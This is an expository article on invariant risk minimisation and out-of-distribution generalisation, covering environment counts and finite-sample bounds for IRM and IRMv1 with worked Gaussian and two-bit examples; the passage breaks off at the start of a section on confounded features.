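# Finite-Sample Guarantees for Invariant Learning and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

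## What is an invariant predictor, and what does a finite-sample guarantee promise?

Invariant learning is a machine learning approach to building models that keep working when the data change. Ordinary training relies on future examples coming from the same distribution as the training examples, but often they don't. When a model is used in a new hospital or country, patterns that held in the training data can stop holding. Invariant learning methods compare data from several sources and try to build a predictor that uses only the patterns all the sources share. The idea grew out of statistical work on causality in the mid-2010s and reached deep learning in 2019.

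The field's founding theorems mostly describe what happens with unlimited data from each source. Finite-sample theory studies how far their conclusions still hold with a fixed number of examples, which depends a good deal on the method and the kind of data.

In the standard example, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a network has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Real systems have made this kind of mistake. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays that relied on cues about where an image came from rather than on the state of the lungs.

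Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Each country is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Grass is associated with cows in both countries, but background is a spurious feature because the strength of that association differs between them. The animal's shape is an invariant (or core) feature because it has the same relation to the label in both. The change from 80% to 90% is the only evidence in the data that background is spurious, and shuffling the two collections together removes it.

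Ordinary training does exactly that. Write R_e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, which is its expected loss 𝔼[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on inputs X and labels Y from that environment. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the training data and picks the f with the lowest average loss. The aim of invariant learning is a low out-of-distribution (OOD) risk,

R_OOD(f) = max over e in F of R_e(f),

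where F is a family of environments that contains the training environments and also ones that nobody has sampled.

The choice of F matters because no predictor does well on every conceivable distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what any OOD method has to assume: the environments share some mechanism, the training environments vary enough to expose the unstable cues, and the learning rule favours stable structure over shortcuts. It distinguishes this problem, domain generalisation, from domain adaptation, where the learner also has some data from the deployment environment, and from OOD detection, where the task is to detect inputs that differ from the training data.

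### Invariant predictors, IRM and IRMv1

A predictor can be split into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across a set of environments if the same w minimises the risk R_e(w∘Φ) in every one of them. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best w is a conditional expectation, so the definition requires that inputs with the same features Φ(X) have the same average label in every environment. Shape meets this requirement, but background does not, because the share of cows among grassy pictures differs between the two countries.

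A small regression problem from the same paper illustrates this. Let X₁ be normal with mean 0 and variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. Two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a slope of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. Regressing Y on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which also differs between the environments.

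Only the first regression is stable, but it has by far the largest training error of the three. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, whereas a predictor using X₂ gets below 1. Someone who expected to meet only these two environments would do much better using X₂. Using X₁ alone is justified only if F contains environments where something interferes with X₂, for instance by fixing it at a million.

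Under squared loss, the invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk over F if two assumptions made by Ahuja and colleagues hold. The first is that the conditional mean and variance of Y given the invariant features are the same throughout F. The second is that F contains at least one environment where the rest of the input adds no information about Y. The invariant predictor then has the same risk in every environment, equal to that conditional variance. No predictor can have lower risk in the environment where the rest of the input adds no information, so none can have lower worst-case risk over F.

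Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the definition into a training problem:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The sum favours accuracy on the training data, and the constraint rules out representations on which different environments would need different classifiers. The sum is needed because a useless representation, such as one that maps every input to zero, can satisfy the constraint. The problem is bi-level, so checking the constraint for even a single Φ requires solving one minimisation per environment, which is impractical for a neural network.

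Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed IRMv1, the version that people actually run:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is now a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the risk in environment e would change under a slight rescaling of the prediction. If the gradient is zero in every environment, 1 is the optimal multiplier in all of them at once, so rescaling would not lower the risk in any of them. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily nonzero gradients are penalised, and λ = 0 recovers ERM.

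For squared loss the gradient is 2𝔼[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)]. In the regression example, it is zero in both environments for Φ(X) = X₁. For the pooled fit on X₂ alone, Φ(X) = 0.968·X₂, it is +0.62 in the first environment and −0.62 in the second, so a smaller multiplier would slightly reduce the risk in the first and a larger one would slightly reduce it in the second. The penalty on a spurious feature can be small compared with the reduction in risk from using it. Here the squared gradients sum to 0.78, while the summed risk is 1.9 for the X₂ fit and 30 for X₁, so X₁ has the lower IRMv1 objective of the two only when λ exceeds about 36.

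If one insists on an exactly zero gradient, the example comes out very cleanly. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ the condition is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The condition must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The only predictors that satisfy it in both environments are the invariant predictor and the trivial one that always outputs zero, and the invariant predictor has the lower risk.

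Rescaling is a much weaker test than the one in the definition, where w may be any function. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that for these losses every invariant predictor passes the rescaling test, but other predictors can pass it too. The paper's counterexample has a label and two inputs, each ±1. The first input matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. Full IRM ignores the second input and has a test loss of 0.18, the same as in training. ERM has a test loss of 0.28. The rescaling version, which is the limit of IRMv1 for very large λ, has 0.38, so it relies on the unstable input more heavily than ERM does. Adding similar training environments, with the second input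 wrong less than 28% of the time, doesn't change the solution. These results use exact expectations, with no sampling error, so a theorem about IRM does not automatically apply to IRMv1.

### A Gaussian model with two environments

Questions about sample size are easier to study in a model where the error of any classifier has a one-line formula. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input x is a point in d dimensions, normally distributed with mean y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s and variance σ² in each direction. The vectors μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular. In the photograph example, μ_c would be the direction of animal shape and μ_s the direction of background.

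Environments differ only in a number θ, between −1 and 1. Its magnitude sets how strongly the background correlates with the label, and its sign sets the direction. The training data come from two environments, with values θ₁ and θ₂.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is now a whole vector of weights. It errs when y(w·x) is negative. Since y² = 1, multiplying x by y turns its mean into μ_c + θμ_s whichever label came up. So y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s) and standard deviation σ|w|. The chance that it falls below zero is

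error at θ = Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ|w|) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The robust error of w is the largest value of this over all θ from −1 to 1, so it is the OOD risk for this family, counted in mistakes. A classifier has the same error at every θ exactly when w·μ_s = 0.

Suppose |μ_c| = 1, |μ_s| = 2 and σ = 1, so the background is the stronger signal. The classifier w = μ_c + μ_s has w·μ_c = 1, w·μ_s = 4 and |w| = √5. At θ = 1, its error is Q(5/√5) = Q(2.24), about 1.3%. At θ = −1, its error is Q(−3/√5) = Q(−1.34), about 91%. The classifier w = μ_c has error Q(1), about 16%, for every θ.

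| θ | Error of μ_c + μ_s | Error of μ_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 16% |
| 0 | 33% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 16% |
| −1 | 91% | 16% |

With unlimited data from θ = 1 alone, ordinary training would learn μ_c + μ_s, the best classifier for that setting. This classifier outperforms μ_c only when θ is above about 0.31, and it does worse than random guessing when θ is below −0.25. No classifier can have a robust error below the 16% achieved by μ_c. As in the regression case, this is because the background carries no information at θ = 0, where the lowest possible error is 16%.

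An invariant classifier protects against changes between environments, but it can sacrifice a lot of accuracy to do so. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains that the optimal invariant predictor differs from the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one for a given environment, because the Bayes classifier uses whatever is informative there. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of classifying cows and camels. If the animals stand on their usual ground 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, an invariant method ignores the background, which can reduce accuracy in any new environment where the usual ground is still more common.

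### The form of a guarantee

Under a finite-sample guarantee, a predictor learned from n examples in each of E environments has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that stated assumptions about the data and the class of predictors hold. The bound can fail with probability up to δ because the training sample is random and may be unrepresentative.

ERM has a textbook guarantee of this shape, which Ahuja and colleagues restate. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of predictors and no loss exceeds L in size. If the total number of examples N is greater than

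(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor that ERM returns has a risk within ν of the best in H. For L = 1, a million candidate predictors, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 14,000 examples. The risk in question is the average over the training environments, though. A learner that saw only θ = 1 could meet this guarantee perfectly, return μ_c + μ_s, and still be wrong 91% of the time at θ = −1. More data would only make it settle on μ_c + μ_s more firmly.

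A guarantee for invariant learning has to bound the error over the whole family F. Wald and colleagues prove such a bound for a two-stage training method under the Gaussian model. They assume that θ₁ and θ₂ differ by more than 0.1, since identical environments give no way to tell which feature is spurious. They also assume that μ_c and μ_s are long enough relative to the noise, the dimension and the size of the smaller sample. Under these assumptions, the robust error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As is common in this literature, the theorem establishes that suitable constants exist without giving their values, so we can tell how the required signal grows with d and shrinks with sample size, but not how many examples are needed.

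The error bound can also apply to a single target environment rather than the worst case. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the learner a few labelled examples from the target and compare the learned predictor with the best linear predictor for that target. In that setting, protecting against every conceivable shift can hurt performance on the target.

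A population theorem has the same form, with n set to infinity. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinite samples to study the training objective apart from sampling effects, which is a sensible way to find out whether an objective is worth minimising. But the theorem gives no information about a model trained on n points, because training then minimises the average over those points instead of the expectation. Connecting the two requires a bound on how far they can differ across all the predictors the learner might choose, which a population theorem doesn't provide.

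A predictor's error on a finite sample can be far above its infinite-data limit. In the Gaussian example, let half the training data have θ = 1 and half θ = −1, and let the learner take w to be the average of y·x over all N examples. The background cancels, so with unlimited data w converges to μ_c and the error converges to 16% in every environment. Now suppose N = 100 and d = 10,000. The average also contains noise of length about σ√(d/N) = 10, while the useful part has length 1. The error is then about Q(0.1), or 46%, at every θ, so the classifier is nearly invariant but barely better than chance. With 10,000 examples the error is about 24%, and reaching 16% takes roughly a million. The limit is the same for every d, so these finite-sample errors can't be worked out from it.

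Exact invariance is even more sensitive to sampling error. In the regression example, the two conditions forced b² = 0. With estimated covariances, they force b² to equal a small number whose sign depends on the sample. If it is positive, the solutions near X₁ put some weight on X₂, and if it is negative, there is no solution near X₁. Kamath and colleagues give a numerical case with inputs of ±1 and three training environments, in which the rescaling version of IRM finds the invariant predictor. When they shift the probabilities by at most 0.005, roughly as sampling might, the only remaining solution predicts zero for every input. They expect IRMv1 with a fixed λ to be more robust, since it tolerates small violations. But then λ has to grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, and determining that rate is itself a finite-sample question.

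Wald and colleagues observed in 2022 that most guarantees for invariant learning assumed infinite data, and Kostin and colleagues still described the finite-sample gains as underexplored in June 2026. Four separate limits keep the population theorems from applying directly to a trained model.

The number of environments limits what a method can learn, even with unlimited data from each one. In a linear model, Rosenfeld and colleagues find that IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and relies on spurious features otherwise. The number of samples also matters, because a method with many environments can still estimate each one too poorly to tell a stable relation from one that varies across environments.

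High dimension causes problems partly by adding noise, as in the example with 10,000 coordinates. A model with more parameters than examples can also fit its training set perfectly, and Wald and colleagues prove that in some settings a model that does so cannot be invariant.

Computation would remain a limit even without the other three. Gu and colleagues suppose the learner knows the exact covariances in two environments, so there is no sampling error. They show that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists on some subset of the inputs is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

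## How many training environments are needed if data in each is unlimited?

With unlimited data, the learner knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in each training environment. If a method still relies on spurious features, more samples won't help, but more environments might. The number of environments a method needs in this setting to stop relying on spurious features is its environment complexity. For linear IRM, this number grows in proportion to the number of spurious dimensions. For IRMv1, in some cases even infinitely many environments don't help.

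### Counting equations in the linear case

Arjovsky and colleagues prove the original theorem for data of the form Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the core variables Z₁. The learner sees only X, a vector of d numbers that mixes Z₁ linearly with other variables Z₂. Z₂ may correlate with Z₁ and ε in any way, and differently in each environment. The theorem assumes that some linear map recovers Z₁ from X, so there is a vector v* with v*·X = γ·Z₁. This v* is the invariant predictor.

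The representation Φ is a d×d matrix of rank r, and the classifier w is a vector, so together they predict with v = Φᵀw. Under squared loss, w is optimal in environment e exactly when Φq_e = 0, where

q_e = 𝔼_e[XXᵀ](v − v*) − 𝔼_e[Xε].

IRM's constraint therefore puts every q_e in the nullspace of Φ, which has only d − r dimensions. The theorem's diversity condition, called linear general position of degree r, requires more than d − r + d/r environments. It also requires the vectors q_e to span more than d − r dimensions no matter which nonzero vector replaces v − v*. If v differed from v*, the q_e would then span too many dimensions to fit in the nullspace. So any rank-r representation that satisfies the constraint in training gives the invariant predictor in every environment.

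The formula d − r + d/r comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The E vectors q_e form the rows of a matrix. Reducing its rank to d − r requires r(E − d + r) independent equations to hold, and v supplies d unknowns. Once r(E − d + r) exceeds d, a wrong v can satisfy all the equations only by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the sets of covariance matrices for which this happens have measure zero. With d = 100, the condition requires at least 200 environments at rank 1, 101 at rank 10 and 12 at rank 90. If X consists of d_c core and d_s spurious dimensions and Φ keeps exactly the core, E must exceed d_s + 1 + d_s/d_c.

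*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this theorem as the main generalisation result of the original IRM paper, and it covers only linear Φ and w. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the IRM objective doesn't control the rank of Φ, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee anything about the solution IRM finds. The theorem also gives no lower bound on E.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In the two-input regression example, it would require four environments at rank 1, although two are enough to identify the invariant predictor. In their simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label, IRMv1 recovered the causal weights much more accurately than ERM in most settings, using three environments of 1,000 samples each. However, the measure-zero argument assumes that the covariance matrices can vary freely. If environments differ only in one number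 that enters the covariances linearly, like σ² in the regression example, the q_e never span more than two dimensions. General position can then fail in a high-dimensional problem, no matter how many environments there are.

### The threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues get a sharper count by assuming more about the data. Their model generalises the Gaussian one described earlier, and the two labels need not be equally likely. The core features z_c have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each of d_c directions, and the spurious features z_s have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in each of d_s directions. Only μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment, and μ_e can be any vector in d_s dimensions instead of lying on one line. The learner sees x = f(z_c, z_s), where f loses no information.

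Take f and Φ to be linear. If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies IRM's constraint, uses spurious features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor. To see why, consider a single normal feature with mean ±m and variance s². The log-odds of the label are 2m/s² times the feature's value (plus a constant if the classes are unbalanced), so the same classifier is optimal in every environment where m/s² is the same. For a unit vector p, the feature p·z_s has mean ±p·μ_e and variance σ_e². It is therefore enough to find p and a number t > 0 with

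p·μ_e = t·σ_e² for every training environment e.

For a given t, these are E linear equations in d_s unknowns. If the means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution, which can be rescaled to a unit vector.

Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1, with means (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum divided by √2 has mean 2.12 in both, so it satisfies the constraint exactly. A classifier using only this sum has an error of 1.7%. If |μ_c| = σ_c = 1 and the classes are balanced, the best invariant predictor has an error of 16%. IRM's solution combines the sum with the core features and has an error of about 1% in training, but 93% in an environment where the spurious means change sign. Even with unlimited data from the two training environments, the sum would still appear stable. A third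 environment with mean (2, −1) would show that it isn't, because no direction has the same mean in all three.

If E > d_s and the means and variances satisfy certain non-degeneracy conditions, every nontrivial linear solution of the constraint ignores the spurious features. But when the variances differ between environments, the condition on them can't hold at exactly E = d_s + 1, and a non-invariant solution can remain. Suppose one core feature has mean ±1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature has mean ±2 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean ±3 and variance 2 in the second. The combination 1.618·z_c + z_s has a mean equal in size to its variance in both environments (3.618 and 4.618), so the same classifier is optimal in both, even though E = 2 and d_s = 1. Its error is below 3%, so IRM would favour it over the core feature alone. For environments in general position, d_s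 + 1 are enough if the variances are equal, and d_s + 2 are enough if they differ.

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran IRM on data from their model with three core and six spurious dimensions. The core features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as the correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Some runs did so with exactly six, perhaps because the optimiser did not find the one remaining bad solution. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

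Linear IRM needs roughly d_s environments, so images with hundreds of spurious features would require hundreds. How fast the number grows depends on the method as well as the data, since procedures that match and remove unstable features in rounds can succeed with a number that grows only logarithmically in d_s.

### Nonlinear representations

In the linear theorems, each new environment removes a degree of freedom from the set of solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend this to nonlinear Φ but could not formulate a suitable general-position condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong in the nonlinear case and support their argument with an explicit construction.

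Let all spurious variances equal 1. In high dimension, nearly all of a Gaussian lies at a distance of about √d_s from its mean. Draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and its mirror image −μ_e, with a radius slightly larger than √d_s. Inside the balls, let Φ output only the core features. Outside them, let it output the core and spurious features together. Then put the ERM classifier on top. This predictor agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a fraction p of the training distribution, and on that fraction it agrees with ERM. For a ball of radius √(κd_s) with κ > 1,

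p = exp(−d_s · min(κ − 1, (κ − 1)²)/8).

With d_s = 1,000 and κ = 1.5, p is below 10⁻¹³. IRM's gradient penalty for this predictor shrinks like p², so it is negligible at any ordinary λ. The predictor also has ERM's lower risk outside the balls. Its penalised objective can therefore be lower than that of the true invariant predictor.

If a test environment's spurious mean is somewhat more than the balls' radius away from every training mean and its mirror image, nearly all the environment's points fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Adding environments helps only if the balls come close to covering the space of possible spurious means, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do about as well.

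This failure is weaker than the linear one because the penalty is tiny but not zero, so enforcing the constraint exactly, with the distributions known exactly, could still rule this predictor out. For a fixed λ, more samples don't remove the problem, and even telling the two predictors apart would take a number of samples exponential in d_s. Kamath and colleagues also note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie.

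### The two-bit example

The counterexample from Kamath and colleagues described earlier is low-dimensional, with two inputs of ±1, and its environments are not separated. It simplifies Colored MNIST, in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlates with the label. The stable input X₁ represents the digit and disagrees with the label Y with probability α. The unstable input X₂ represents the colour and disagrees with Y with probability β_e in environment e. With α = 0.1 and β_e = 0.2 and 0.25, the version of IRM that tests only rescaling relied on colour more than ERM did.

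Léon Bottou, one of the authors of IRM, worked out why in closed form. Write a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e for the correlations of the two bits with the label, and take a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to rescaling is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab_e·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b_e·w₂.

Both sides are linear in b_e. If the equation holds for two different values of b_e, it holds for all of them, so two environments already impose everything that any number of environments in this family could. Separating the terms with and without b_e leaves two conditions, w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁ and 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant one. If w₂ isn't zero, then

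w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

These extra solutions exist when a² > 1/2, which means α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. They don't arise in the original Colored MNIST, where α = 0.25, and the rescaling version recovers the digit. At α = 0.1, the solution with positive w₂ is 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂.

The next table compares its output with the average label that each training environment actually has for the same inputs.

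| Input | Average label, β = 0.2 | Average label, β = 0.25 | Output of 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

The average labels differ between environments, so this predictor violates the full IRM constraint. It is slightly too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Multiplying every output by the same number can't correct both errors, and the errors cancel in the gradient in each environment.

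For any predictor with zero gradient, half the mean squared error equals (1 − 𝔼[w₁X₁Y + w₂X₂Y])/2. This is 0.18 for the invariant predictor and (0.5 − 0.331b_e)/2 for the extra solution. The extra solution has the lower loss whenever β_e is below about 0.288, so adding environments in that range doesn't change the result. The result would change only if the average β_e across the training environments were above that threshold.

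The IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM solution to this one as λ grows. The weight on colour rises from 0.25 at λ = 0 to 0.33 in the limit, so a stronger invariance penalty makes the predictor less invariant. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, whereas IRMv1 had clearly outperformed ERM on the original task.

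Full IRM can also go wrong because a predictor's risk can vary between environments even when the average label given its output does not. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two competing invariant predictors, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂, where each input is −1, 0 or 1. X₁ always has the same distribution, but X₂ is zero more often in some environments, and a zero carries no information about the label. The loss of 0.3X₁ is always 0.47, while the loss of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ runs from −1/6 to 1/3. If all the training environments have θ < 0, IRM returns 0.3X₂, whose worst-case loss is 0.50, slightly worse than that of 0.3X₁ and the same as always predicting zero.

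### When the IRM solution does minimise OOD risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linearity or Gaussian data. They split the input into X₁ and X₂ and let F contain every joint distribution with the same conditional distribution of Y given X₁. Φ and w can be any continuous functions. They call Φ invariant if the whole conditional distribution of Y given Φ(X), and not only its mean, is the same across environments. Under squared loss, every solution of the IRM problem minimises OOD risk over F if four conditions hold:

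- every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all of F;
- the training environments together cover all possible values of X₁;
- the feature space has more dimensions than X₁;
- the conditional density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, they replace the last condition with the requirement that at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

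The proof has two main steps. First, predicting 𝔼[Y | X₁] minimises OOD risk, because F contains environments where X₂ is pure noise. Second, a representation invariant over all of F can depend only on X₁. A representation Φ that gives different outputs for (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂′) fails to be invariant across two environments in F where X₁ always equals x₁. In the first, X₂ equals x₂ when Y falls in some set N and x₂′ otherwise, and in the second the two values are swapped. The output Φ(x₁, x₂) then means that Y is certainly in N in the first environment and certainly outside it in the second. With X₂ excluded, minimising the training risk leads to 𝔼[Y | X₁] everywhere, because the training data are assumed to have full support.

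The main difficulty is the condition that training invariances extend to all of F. The proof uses two extreme environments, and real training sets usually lack anything similar. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model with E ≤ d_s, the condition fails because the direction p is stable in training but unstable elsewhere. Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem assumes an exact solution of the constrained problem, so it isn't contradicted by Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear example, which concerns the penalised objective, or by the failure of IRMv1 on the two-bit data. The example with two competing invariant predictors doesn't contradict the theorem either. If F contained every distribution with the same relation between X₁ and Y, X₂ would no longer be invariant over F, and the training environments would violate the condition.

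Kamath and colleagues prove that two environments are almost always enough to meet this condition for full IRM when inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, meaning that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and almost any two environments are enough to reveal every unstable grouping. When inputs are continuous, there are infinitely many representations, and some of them can fit the particular training environments, as p does. Even with finitely many inputs, it isn't enough for the probabilities to be continuous. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous path of two-bit environments on which α stays at 0.1 for the first quarter and then starts to change, so even infinitely many environments from the first quarter wouldn't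 show that α changes later.

Toyota and Fukumizu therefore do not say how many environments are needed in their general setting. As of 2023, they knew of sufficient conditions for training invariances to extend to F only in simple linear models, and they listed the general case as an unsolved problem for all invariance-based methods. They also left open how far the IRM solution's OOD risk can be above the minimum when the condition fails.

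## How many samples does invariant risk minimisation need?

The results on environment complexity assume exact expectations. Ahuja and colleagues replace these with averages over N samples, in what they describe as the first finite-sample analysis of IRM. They find that IRM and ERM need about the same number of samples when the relation between the whole input and the label is stable across environments. When it isn't, ERM generally converges to the wrong predictor, but IRM gets close to the right one if the environments are varied enough.

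### Estimating the penalty

Tiny sampling errors can leave an exact invariance constraint with no useful solution, so the analysis allows some slack. Let g_e(Φ) be IRMv1's gradient in environment e, and let π_e be that environment's share of the data. The penalty is

G(Φ) = Σ_e π_e · g_e(Φ)²,

and the problem is to

minimise R(Φ) over all Φ in H with G(Φ) ≤ ε,

where R is the average risk over the training environments and H is a finite set of candidate predictors. Setting ε = 0 gives back the exact constraint. The learner solves an empirical version of this problem, with estimates in place of R and G.

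The average training loss is a good estimate of R. G is harder to estimate because it contains squares of expectations, and the square of a sample average overestimates the square of the expectation on average. If h is the gradient on a single example, the square of its average over n examples has expectation g_e² + Var(h)/n.

This bias can make an invariant predictor look less invariant than one that relies on a spurious feature. In the earlier regression example, the true penalty, averaged over the two environments, is 0 for the invariant predictor X₁ and 0.39 for the pooled fit on X₂. With 100 samples per environment, the expected squared average gradient is about 10 for X₁ and 1.5 for the X₂ fit, because the gradient for X₁ varies much more between examples.

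Ahuja and colleagues avoid the bias by splitting each environment's data into pairs, multiplying the two gradients in each pair and averaging the products. This works because, when h₁ and h₂ come from two independent examples in the same environment, h₁h₂ has expectation g_e². Arjovsky and colleagues had already used this idea in training, multiplying gradients from two separate mini-batches.

The paired estimate is an average of N/2 independent terms. If no single gradient exceeds L′ in size, each term lies between −L′² and L′². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average is likely to fall from its expectation, then shows that the estimate for one predictor is off by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−Nt²/(4L′⁴)). Multiplying this bound by |H| gives a bound on the probability that the estimate is off by more than t for any of the candidates.

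### Why the gap around ε matters

A small error in the estimated penalty can cause a large error in the choice of predictor. In the regression example with ε = 0.38, the X₂ fit narrowly fails the constraint because its penalty is 0.39. If sampling error lowers its estimated penalty by 0.01, the X₂ fit passes the constraint and replaces X₁ as the solution, because its average training risk is about 1, compared with 15 for X₁.

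The proof therefore requires the empirical constraint to admit exactly the same predictors as the true one. Let κ be the smallest value of |G(Φ) − ε| over H, so that no candidate's penalty is closer to the threshold than κ. If every estimate is within κ/2 of the truth, every candidate ends up on the correct side. Ahuja and colleagues' general result (Proposition 2) is that if no loss exceeds L in size, κ is positive and

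N > max{16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²} · log(4|H|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every solution of the empirical problem satisfies the true constraint and has a risk within ν of the best predictor that does. The second term in the maximum is nearly the same as in the ERM guarantee.

The size of H enters the formula only through a logarithm, but it also affects κ. If a million candidates had penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1, some candidate's penalty would lie within 0.0000005 of any threshold in that range. With L′ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound would then exceed 10¹⁵ samples. Since κ depends on the unknown distributions, a practitioner can't check it in advance.

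In a continuous class, κ is usually zero. For that case, Ahuja and colleagues loosen the empirical constraint slightly and assume that the set of allowed predictors doesn't change abruptly as ε grows. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) also uses a condition of this kind, an explicit margin condition, to give a finite-sample guarantee for recovering invariant sets of input variables.

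This general result compares the empirical solution only with the solution for unlimited data, which may be poor. In the two-bit example with α = 0.1, the predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ has zero penalty and a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. If both are in H, more data makes IRM with a small slack more likely to reject the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues therefore want a finite-sample version of full IRM that would require the classifier's risk in each environment to be within ε of the lowest achievable with the same representation. They leave open how to implement it.

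### When the whole input has a stable relation to the label

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the average label for a given input, m(x) = 𝔼[Y | X = x], does not. No feature is spurious in the sense used here, and ERM and IRM have the same target, m. Ahuja and colleagues assume squared loss and that H contains m. They prove (Proposition 4) that ERM returns a predictor with a risk within ν of m's at the sample size in its textbook guarantee. The condition for IRM is

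N > max{ (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ), (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(4/δ) }.

The first term is nearly the same as ERM's requirement. The second term doesn't depend on |H|, and κ doesn't appear, because the constraint no longer has to sort every candidate correctly. The best candidate, m, has zero penalty, so it is enough for m to pass the constraint.

With L = L′ = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ν = ε = 0.1, ERM needs about 14,000 samples and IRM about 14,600. This similarity depends on ε. If ε is 0.01 and ν is still 0.1, the second term rises to about 700,000. Ahuja and colleagues call the two methods similar for large hypothesis classes, where the first term dominates, but with ε = 0.01 the first term would dominate only if H had more than 10³⁷⁰ members.

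The guarantee also concerns average training risk. A predictor close to m on average could still be far from it on rare inputs, and a new environment might contain many such inputs. Ahuja and colleagues rule this out only when ν is smaller than the gap between the risks of any two candidates, because both methods then return m itself.

### Confounded and anti-causal features

Both anti-causal and confounded features can be spurious. An anti-causal feature is an effect of the label, like X₂ in the regression example, while a confounded feature shares a hidden cause with the label.

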